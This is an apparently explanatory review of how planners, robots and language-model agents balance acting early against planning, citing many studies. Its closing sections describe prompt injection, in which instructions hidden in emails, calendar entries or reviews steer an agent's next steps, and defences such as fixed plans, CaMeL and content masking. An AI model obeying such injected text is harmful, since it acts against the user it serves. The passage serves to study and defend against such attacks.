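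An action isn't always safe just because the agent can reverse it. The airport passenger can take a train back, but not in time to catch the taxi. An action that can't be undone is even riskier, which is why a developer may do well to wait before clearing a forest.

Even an action that all the candidate plans share can be a mistake. The planner may not have found the best plan yet, and that plan may start with a different action. The action can also come too early. For example, every menu may include ice cream, but it will melt if the robot takes it out of the freezer and then plans for half an hour.

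Coles and colleagues adapted the 2023 model for use in a working planner. They found that its estimates of success could be far too optimistic, especially early in the search. When a planner only searches, a bad estimate wastes a little computing time, but when it can also act, a bad estimate may make the goal unreachable. Their planner therefore starts an action k only if

P(success if k starts now) > P(success if the agent waits) + θ

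and if it has already examined at least ten search nodes, or partial plans, that begin with k. They tried values of 0.25, 0.1 and 0.025 for the threshold θ. If an action looks promising but the planner has explored it too little, the planner first concentrates its search on plans that begin with it. This is a rough way to account for the value of observing, where the observation is the result of further computation.

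The main tests used problems from the RoboCup Logistics League, in which one, two or three robots supply machines in a model factory. Coles and colleagues varied the number of nodes the planner could examine per second. A slower planner examines fewer nodes before the same deadline, so it is under more time pressure.

When the planner was slow, acting early solved more problems than completing the plan first. As the planner got faster, the difference shrank. With an infinitely fast computer, the agent would do best to complete the plan first, since planning would cause no delay. In a second set of problems about office deliveries, nearly every version of the planner solved nearly every problem.

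When Coles and colleagues let the planner act after examining only one node, it did worse at higher speeds than a planner that never acted early. Acting early therefore helped only when the planner gathered some evidence first. All these tests were simulations in which actions never failed or took longer than expected.

### Keeping a system safe while it plans

An agent can also separate urgent reactions from slow planning. In the 1990s, researchers built control systems with a fast component that kept the system safe while a planner worked. *The CIRCA Model of Planning and Execution* (Goldman, Musliner and colleagues, 1997) describes one, the Cooperative Intelligent Real-Time Control Architecture.

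In one example, CIRCA controls a simulated robot arm that packs parts from a conveyor belt into a box. If an emergency light comes on, the arm has to press a button within 30 seconds. A real-time component runs a fixed loop of tests and reactions, such as "if the light is on and the gripper is empty, press the button". Meanwhile, a planner works on harder problems, such as how to pack a part with an unfamiliar shape. The arm puts those parts on a nearby table until the planner finds a solution and sends the real-time component a new set of reactions.

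To guarantee safety, CIRCA's planner needs a reaction to every possible failure, and the reaction's longest possible delay must be shorter than the shortest time in which the failure could occur. Pressing the button takes up to two seconds, so the loop has to check the light often enough that checking and pressing together always take less than 30 seconds. The arm can't press the button while it holds a part, so the planner has to allow for that too. If no schedule meets all the deadlines, the planner has to revise the plan. The guarantee depends on the time limits in the model being accurate.

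In NASA's design for the Deep Space One probe, a plan typically covered two weeks, and one of its activities was making the next plan. This is close to Munson's proposal, because the planner could account for the time and resources that planning would take when it scheduled that activity. *Robust Periodic Planning and Execution for Autonomous Spacecraft* (Pell, Gat and colleagues, 1997) describes the design before the launch, so it reports no results from the flight.

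When it was time to make a new plan, the executive sent the planner the current plan, with notes on what had happened so far. The planner used the rest of the current plan to predict where the spacecraft would be when the new plan began. Meanwhile, the executive kept carrying out the current plan, and it then joined the two plans. Short plans helped because the results of engine burns were uncertain, but planning was slow on the onboard computer, which was a reason to make plans longer.

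If a plan failed, the executive put the spacecraft into a stable standby mode and asked for a new plan. This was safe, but during a comet encounter, the comet would be out of sight before the new plan was ready, and the mission would lose all its observations. Pell and colleagues therefore gave activities flexible start and end times. If the engine didn't start at the first attempt, for example, the executive could try again without replanning.

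### Computing the next movement during the current one

Many recent robots face the same problem within fractions of a second. Their controllers are vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movement commands. These models are too slow to compute each command separately, so they produce a batch of future commands at once.

*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) uses a two-armed robot that needs a new command every 20 milliseconds. The model produces 50 commands at a time, enough for one second. Computing a batch the usual way takes 76 milliseconds, and network latency adds another 10 to 20.

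A robot usually carries out part of a batch of actions, stops, and waits for the next batch. The pauses slow the robot down and change how it moves, which can lead to mistakes. The robot can avoid pausing by computing the next batch while it moves, but then the two batches may not fit together. If the old batch takes the arm over an obstacle and the new one takes it underneath, the arm jerks when it switches. Averaging the two could send the arm straight into the obstacle.

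The solution that Black and colleagues propose, real-time chunking, has four steps:

1. While the robot carries out one batch, the model starts computing the next from the latest image.
2. The program estimates from recent delays how many commands the robot will carry out before the new batch is ready.
3. It copies those commands from the old batch into the start of the new one, since the robot is certain to carry them out.
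4. The model fills in the rest so that it continues smoothly from there. The old batch still influences the commands just after the copied ones, but less and less further ahead.

The robot therefore always acts on somewhat old information. Suppose it starts computing a new batch every ten commands, and computing a batch takes as long as carrying out six commands. When the robot carries out the last command it uses from a batch, the image that command is based on is 300 milliseconds old.

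Black and colleagues tested the method on six tasks, including folding shirts, plugging in network cables and lighting a candle with a match. They ran 480 trials, some with added delays of 100 or 200 milliseconds, and measured the share of each task completed per unit of time. Real-time chunking did equally well with and without the added delays, while the robot that paused got steadily slower as the delay grew. With two methods based on averaging, the delays made the arms shake so much that the robot's safety stop switched them off. Real-time chunking was faster than pausing even when the researchers subtracted the time spent pausing, because the robot made fewer mistakes.

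Fitting the batches together takes extra computation, which increased the model's own delay from 76 to 97 milliseconds. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by simulating the delay during training, so that the model learns to continue from commands that are already fixed. On a robot that built cardboard boxes and made espresso, this reduced the total delay from 135 to 108 milliseconds. The two versions were about equally fast and successful, and both were faster than pausing.

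Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also train for delays in *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking*, and they report how much delays matter without such training. The table gives average success rates on 12 simulated tasks that involve fast movements, with commands in batches of eight.

| Delay, in commands | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches to each new batch without adjustment | 82.8% | 70.2% | 63.9% | 52.5% | 45.1% |
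| Trained for delays | 88.8% | 87.9% | 85.9% | 81.7% | 77.9% |

The next test used a real arm with a total delay of 122 to 140 milliseconds. In the hardest task, the arm had to grasp objects such as a Rubik's cube only a centimeter narrower than its open gripper. The arm completed 46 percent of the task on average when it switched batches without adjustment, and 67 percent when it paused. It completed 75 percent with real-time chunking and 81 percent with the new method. Moving while computing can therefore be worse than waiting if the batches don't fit together.

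The two teams got different results with longer delays. Wang and colleagues found that real-time chunking got much worse when they added 75 or 150 milliseconds, whereas the earlier six-task experiment showed no loss with an added 200. Wang's robot received commands 15 times a second, compared with 50 in the earlier experiment, and the tasks were different. Each team was also testing its own method against others, so it isn't clear how well real-time chunking works with long delays in general.

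### Moving targets

In most of these real-robot tasks, the objects stay still until the robot touches them. Delays do more harm when the objects move. On a conveyor belt moving at 20 centimeters per second, an object travels two centimeters in 100 milliseconds, which is more than the gripper's clearance around the cube. *VLALagBench* (2026), a set of tests for measuring the effect of delays, found that a 100-millisecond delay can nearly halve the success rate on moving targets. Computing while the robot moved recovered part of the loss.

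The average success rate can hide some of the effect of delays. *RoboDyna* (2026) measured average delays of 109, 156 and 236 milliseconds for three models, and found that the delays changed which attempts succeeded more than they changed the number of successes. A late movement may miss an object in one attempt and happen to meet it in another. Delays were most harmful when the robot had only a short time to act, such as before an apple left the belt, or had to match a repeating motion.

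How often the robot computes a new batch of commands also matters. *Reflex* (2026) found that robots computing while moving performed worse when updates were rare, because their commands no longer matched what was in front of them. With frequent updates, they performed better than robots that paused to compute. They did best when they computed long batches but carried out only a short part of each.

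Recent methods have brought moderate gains. *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (2026) lets a humanoid robot's fast movement controller run without waiting for the slower model that interprets images and instructions. The robot's success rate was 1.0 to 5.9 percentage points higher than when it paused, depending on the size of the slower model. On tasks that involve grasping and placing moving objects, the most direct comparison method for *RAVEL* (2026) succeeded about 35.5 percent of the time. *RAVEL* reached 44 percent, or 47 percent when the controller also received newer images during the computation, so robots still fail at these tasks more than half the time.

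Robots can also move while a slower planner works on the whole task. Dey, Van Gool and Paudel (2026), in *Asynchronous Reasoning and Control for Efficient Robot Manipulation*, let a robot continue with its current skill, such as picking up an object, while a large model revises the plan. On 120 tasks, adding this planner raised the success rate from 25.2 to 43.9 percent. A robot that stopped and waited for the planner succeeded even more often but used more resources for planning. Waiting probably does little harm when the objects stay still, while a robot that keeps moving may carry out part of a plan that the planner is about to change.

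## How far ahead should language-model agents commit?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as clicking a link or running a search, and reads the results. Websites and files usually stay the same while the model runs, so the agent can stop after every action without missing much. But each stop requires another call to the model, which takes time and costs money. The designer therefore has to choose a commitment length, the number of actions the agent carries out before it decides again.

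### Two common designs

In one design, the model writes a whole plan, and the agent carries it out until something goes wrong. Suppose a user wants the cheapest direct flight to Lisbon added to their calendar. The plan might be to open a travel site, enter the route, filter for direct flights, sort by price, and copy the first result into the calendar. If the site has no filter for direct flights, the third step fails and the model has to write a new plan.

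In the other design, the model chooses one action, reads the result, and then chooses the next. The best-known version is ReAct, in which the model also writes out reasoning before it acts. A ReAct agent would see that the filter was missing before trying to use it. However, it has to call the model for every action, and it can drift from the task because nothing makes it plan beyond the next action.

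### A direct comparison

Huang and colleagues compared the two approaches in October 2026 on 100 problems in each of two text worlds. In the grid of nine rooms, the agent had to reach a coin without knowing how the rooms connected. In a simulated house with five rooms, it had to move an object from one piece of furniture to another without knowing how the rooms connected or where anything was. The models were DeepSeek-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, but Gemini attempted only ten of the household problems because of the budget.

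A committing agent filled the gaps in its knowledge with guesses and planned all the way to the goal. It replanned only when an action failed, such as trying to leave a room on a side with no exit. A cautious agent relied only on the task description and its own observations. It planned as far as those allowed, often only into the next unexplored room, and then replanned.

Each strategy came in two versions, making four methods. In the first version, the language model wrote the actions itself. In the second, it wrote a formal description of the world, from which a classical planner worked out the actions.

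In some of the coin problems, committing agents also received statistics about the floor plans, such as room 3 being directly west of room 8 in 83 percent of cases. The table shows the results for agents that wrote their own actions, averaged over the three models.

| Strategy in the coin world | Problems solved | Failed attempts per problem | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 100% | 0.04 | 4.4 |
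| Committing, without statistics | 99% | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Committing, with statistics | 100% | 1.5 | 2.5 |

All three strategies solved nearly every problem. The committing agents needed about 40 percent fewer calls than the cautious ones with statistics, but only 13 percent fewer without them. A committing agent makes one call for its first plan and another after each failure, so bad guesses add back most of the calls it saves. A cautious agent hardly ever fails, but it needs more calls when the coin is further away. When the shortest route had five or six moves, the cautious agent averaged 6.6 calls, compared with 3.9 for a committing agent with statistics.

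In the house, objects were in realistic places, so the models could use common sense in place of statistics. DeepSeek and Qwen made 33 and 38 percent fewer calls when they committed, but they failed about 2.8 and 2.7 times per problem, compared with 1.3 and 0.1 for the cautious versions. Gemini made slightly more calls when it committed, but ten problems are too few to show much.

The agents that wrote formal descriptions followed the same pattern in the coin world, but many of them made mistakes in the descriptions. In the house, Qwen solved only 26 percent of the problems when it committed and 30 percent when it was cautious. The cautious versions also failed more often there than the committing ones, so caution didn't make up for a bad description.

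As a control, Huang and colleagues gave the agents the complete floor plan in the coin world. Agents that wrote their own actions then solved 98 to 100 percent of the problems with either strategy, making exactly one call per problem. The cautious agents wrote the whole plan at once because they had nothing left to find out. This result is expected, given the proof that a fixed list of actions is good enough in a fully known world.

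The main exception was DeepSeek's cautious version with formal descriptions, which solved 69 percent of these problems, while its committing version solved all of them. The model often failed to update the agent's location in the description after a move, an error that has little to do with how far ahead the agent planned.

### The price of a failed attempt

In the coin world with statistics, committing saved about 1.8 model calls per problem and added about 1.5 failed attempts, so it was worthwhile if a failed attempt was less bad than about 1.2 extra calls. Without statistics, it saved 0.6 calls and added 2.8 failures, so it was worthwhile only if a failure was less bad than about 0.2 extra calls.

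A wrong click on a familiar website may be easy to correct, but a wrong step in a laboratory could ruin a sample. Huang and colleagues recommend that agents commit in the first case and be cautious in the second, although they tested neither setting.

A hybrid strategy started by committing and became cautious after a certain number of failures. With statistics, it averaged 1.1 failed attempts and 2.9 calls, avoiding almost a third of the failures while making about a third of a call more per problem. When the model could choose between the strategies, it behaved almost like a committing agent.

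The 40 percent saving overstates the effect of commitment alone, because the cautious agents never received the statistics. Huang and colleagues count any use of unobserved information as commitment, even if the agent only uses it to decide which room to explore first. An agent that used the statistics this way, trying the most likely direction and then looking, might get much of the saving with few of the failures. Nobody tested such an agent, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of having the statistics from the benefit of planning all the way to the goal.

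The statistics were also unusually good. The researchers calculated them from the test problems themselves and included only connections that occurred at least 80 percent or at most 20 percent of the time.

Even so, the models relied too heavily on the statistics. Huang and colleagues checked how often the formal descriptions included connections that appeared in the statistics but that the agent hadn't observed. They concluded that the models treated the probabilities, especially high ones, almost as facts. This is risky even when the probabilities are right. If a route depends on two independent connections that each exist 83 percent of the time, it works only about 69 percent of the time.

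The format may explain some of this, since the formal language couldn't express that a connection probably exists. But it can't explain all of Gemini's errors. When Gemini had statistics, its failures that contradicted information it already had rose from 0.47 to 0.79 per problem. In some cases, it put a likely connection back into the description after observing that the connection wasn't there.

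### Is the second plan better than the first?

An agent that commits to a plan depends on being able to write a better one after a failure. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) tested this in March 2026 on 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and saving it as the user's home store. The main model was GPT-5-nano, a small one from 2025. The agent wrote a list of subgoals and worked through them. If it repeatedly failed at one, it could revise the list once.

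After replanning, the agents completed more subgoals and succeeded at more of the tasks, even though their new plans were less similar to reference plans based on human experts' annotations. The share of reference steps with an exact counterpart in the agent's plan fell from 60.6 to 56.1 percent, and from 67.7 to 59.0 percent when the agent wrote its plans in a formal planning language.

A likely reason is that the agent had by then seen which links and buttons it could use, so it could write a plan that was less like a person's but easier for it to carry out. Replanning also gave the agent more attempts, so better plans may not account for all the improvement.

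Even when Aghzal and colleagues gave these agents the human plans, they succeeded at only 36.4 percent of the tasks. About a third of their actions changed nothing on the page, and a third of the web addresses they typed in didn't work. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest share of useless actions, 41 percent, and gained very little from replanning. An agent that doesn't understand what its last action did has little new information to use in its next plan.

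Some mistakes, such as deleting an important file, leave no chance to replan. *PreFlect* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the model criticize its plan before the agent carries it out. The model compares the plan with a list of errors from earlier runs, such as failing to check an answer against every condition in the question. The agent can still replan during execution, and the model criticizes each new plan in the same way. On GAIA, a set of research tasks that involve web browsing and other tools, this agent solved 58 percent of the tasks with GPT-4.1 and 59 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest scores among the methods compared.

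### Agents that don't follow their plans

A language model can also write a plan and then do something else. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had models write a plan and added it to an ordinary ReAct agent's instructions. A program then checked whether the agent carried out every step in order, allowing extra actions in between.

On household tasks, software repairs and one of two sets of web tasks, the agents kept to the plan in 12 to 45 percent of runs, depending on the model. On the other set of web tasks, the range was 42 to 68 percent. Longer plans were much harder to follow. On the household tasks, agents kept to 37 to 50 percent of plans with four or five steps, but 5 to 21 percent of plans with six or seven.

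These figures are rough. The checking program agreed only moderately with two human judges, and the judges agreed with each other to about the same degree. It can be unclear whether an agent has carried out a step such as "look for the mug".

Leaving a plan isn't necessarily a mistake either, because the agent may have learned something on the way. To test whether leaving the plan did harm, Oota and colleagues also built programs that made the agent follow a plan. One program held the agent to the original plan, and another let it revise the remaining steps after each step. The table shows the success rates for DeepSeek-V4.

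| Tasks | Plan given as instructions only | Fixed plan, enforced | Plan revised after each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 48.0% | 55.6% | 63.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 36.0% | 37.2% | 39.5% |
| Mind2Web (web tasks) | 3.8% | 4.8% | 5.3% |
| WebArena (web tasks) | 47.2% | 37.2% | 38.9% |

The tests paired each of three models with each of four sets of tasks. Agents that had to follow a fixed plan did better than agents that could ignore theirs in nine of the twelve combinations and worse in two. In these tests, agents that departed from their plans usually did no better than agents that had to follow them.

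Revising the plan after each step had a less consistent effect. It beat the fixed plan in all four cases for DeepSeek-V4 but did worse in five of the eight cases for the other two models. All three models did better with revision on the household tasks, where the agent has to search for things. Several of the other differences were small.

More elaborate methods gave the best results. On the household tasks, DeepSeek-V4 succeeded 84 percent of the time when a coordinating program divided the task into subgoals, and 92 percent of the time when the agent carried out several complete plans and kept the best run. The second method works only if the agent can restart the task for each plan. Much of its advantage may come from having several attempts, since allowing three retries raised the subgoal method's success rate to 96 percent.

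Oota and colleagues also had another model grade the household plans before execution, but the grades barely predicted success on these tasks, with a correlation never higher than 0.18. For DeepSeek-V4, the plans with the best grades succeeded 64 percent of the time, while those from the method that tried several plans got lower grades but succeeded 91 percent of the time.

Agents can also stick to a plan when they should give it up. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding and Exploiting Initialization Anchoring Weakness in Feedback-Based Agent Planning* that the first round of feedback corrected 46 percent of initial plans that pointed in a wrong direction, while the second and third rounds corrected only 13 and 7 percent of those still wrong. An agent that reviews its plan after every step may therefore change its first plan less readily than one would expect from its design.

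### How often to plan

An agent can observe at every step without making a new plan each time. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) varied only how often agents planned. Every agent read the latest observation before each action, but some wrote a new plan after every step, some after every two, four, eight or more steps, and some never. The agents used Llama-3.3-70B to play Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and, in a separate task, to search for a target in a network they could see only in part.

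In both environments, agents that planned at intermediate intervals did better than those that never planned and those that planned at every step, even though planning at every step used the most computation. In the network, the agent that always planned backtracked more than any other, which suggests that it kept changing its plan.

Paglieri and colleagues explain this by comparing the benefit of a new plan with its cost. An agent should make a new plan when

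E[V(new plan) − V(old plan)] > C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise

Here V is the reward the agent can expect if it continues with a given plan. The first two costs are the computation and the delay. The third is the harm from switching between plans that may each be flawed, which they write as

C_noise = k · f · (1 − Q)

where f is how often the agent plans, Q is the average quality of its plans on a scale up to 1, and k is a constant. If the plans were perfect, frequent planning would do no harm of this kind. The formula is a way of thinking about the problem, since Paglieri and colleagues didn't measure k or Q.

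The researchers first told models to plan only when necessary, but this was unreliable because the models often planned either every time or never. They then trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, in two stages. It first imitated 1,024 games in which a larger model had planned at intervals of 2 to 12 steps, and then it learned by trial and error, with a penalty for the length of its plans.

The trained model scored 0.387 in Crafter, practically the same as the 0.379 scored by the untrained model with 70 billion parameters, and it wrote 85 percent less text. Training in the game would have helped the small model even without better timing, so it is more informative to compare small models that learned from the same games with and without the plans. The one that learned to plan did better. Without the first stage, however, a planning agent trained by trial and error did worse than one that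 never planned, so the ability to write plans isn't useful by itself.

As models get cheaper, the cost of computation becomes a weaker reason to keep an old plan. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) uses a mathematical model to examine the extreme case, in which new plans are free. An agent that judges plans only by their quality will then replace its plan at nearly every disturbance. This can be prevented only by counting the burden of the change itself, such as the time other people need to review the new plan. The paper recommends measuring how much each revision changes the plan and penalizing the agent accordingly. The experiments with Crafter suggest that the new plan may also be no better than the old one, which is another reason for restraint.

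A simpler method is to limit how often the agent may replan. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) describes a controller for robots and similar agents that requires a minimum number of steps between calls to the planner. A new plan must also stay in place for a minimum number of steps before another can replace it, although the controller can make exceptions after failures.

### Fixing the plan before reading anything

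Security is another reason to commit, besides saving calls and avoiding erratic changes. Agents read emails, reviews and web pages, many of them written by strangers. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that a model may follow instructions in such text as if the user had given them, which is called prompt injection. If an agent chooses each step after reading the last result, anyone who wrote text in that result has a chance to influence the next step.

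If an agent chooses all its steps before it reads any text from its tools, that text can't add new steps. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The assistant plans to read the calendar and then send an email to the boss's address. If someone has hidden an instruction in a calendar entry, the assistant still sends one email to that address, but the instruction can change what the email says. A fixed plan therefore gives only partial protection, and it doesn't help if the user pastes a harmful instruction into the request itself.

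CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) develops this idea with two language models. One receives only the user's request and trusted information, such as descriptions of the available tools, and writes the plan as a short Python program. The other reads untrusted text, for example to find a date in an email, but can't use any tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and, before each action, checks whether a security policy allows the action to use that data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing Python with a more restricted language, because Python makes it hard to prove where information can end up.

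The program can contain branches, so it is a contingency plan. What the agent reads can determine which branch it takes but can't create a new one. Someone who controls a web page may still steer the agent into the branch they prefer, so the planner has to make sure every branch is acceptable.

### What the protection costs

An agent that writes its whole plan in advance has to specify how to handle tool outputs it hasn't seen. For instance, its program may have to extract a date from a search result before the model knows what the results look like. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add exact descriptions of every tool's output to get reasonable performance, while ordinary agents could look at the output itself.

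Even with these descriptions, CaMeL reduced the number of completed tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to several others. With CaMeL, the success rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better models may be better at writing programs for things they haven't seen, though none can foresee everything.

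Committing to a plan early reduces performance more when the agent has to operate a screen, because it normally needs to see where the buttons are before it can click on them. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes an agent that writes a complete branching plan for a desktop task before it looks at the screen. With this approach, leading models kept at most 57 percent of their performance, although some smaller models improved by up to 19 percent.

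### Why this doesn't contradict Good's theorem

These agents are safer when they don't look. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem that free observation can't hurt, because the theorem covers only agents that draw the right conclusions from what they observe and then choose well. Such an agent would treat an instruction hidden in a product review as evidence that someone had tampered with the page. Reading the review couldn't hurt it, because it could ignore the instruction and carry on with its old plan.

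A language model that may obey instructions in a review doesn't meet this condition. Suppose reading reviews saves the user five minutes on average, but one page in a thousand contains an instruction that the agent would follow, causing damage the user considers as bad as losing 10,000 minutes. Reading then causes damage equivalent to 10 minutes on average and saves only five. The information in the reviews is still useful, and the loss comes entirely from the model following these instructions. If the model ignored nine out of ten of them, the expected damage would fall to one minute and reading would be worthwhile again.

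Designers can also let the agent see more while hiding untrusted content from it. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) describes a system that replaces comments, reviews and advertisements with labeled placeholders before the agent sees the page. The agent can still find the menus and buttons, so it can plan as it goes.

*Secure-CUA* (2026) combines masking with very short plans. At each step, the model writes a small program that specifies what to find out from the untrusted text and how the answer may affect the next action. The system reads the text and runs the program only after the model has finished writing it. The model then looks at the masked screen and writes the next program.

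In tests with 400 web tasks and three models, this agent succeeded 53.6 percent of the time, compared with 55.1 percent for an unprotected agent and 13.2 percent for a version of CaMeL adapted for the same tasks. The earlier designs therefore seem to succeed less often mostly because they plan the whole task in advance, which this kind of protection doesn't require. The agent can commit to one step at a time, as long as it does so before it reads the untrusted text.
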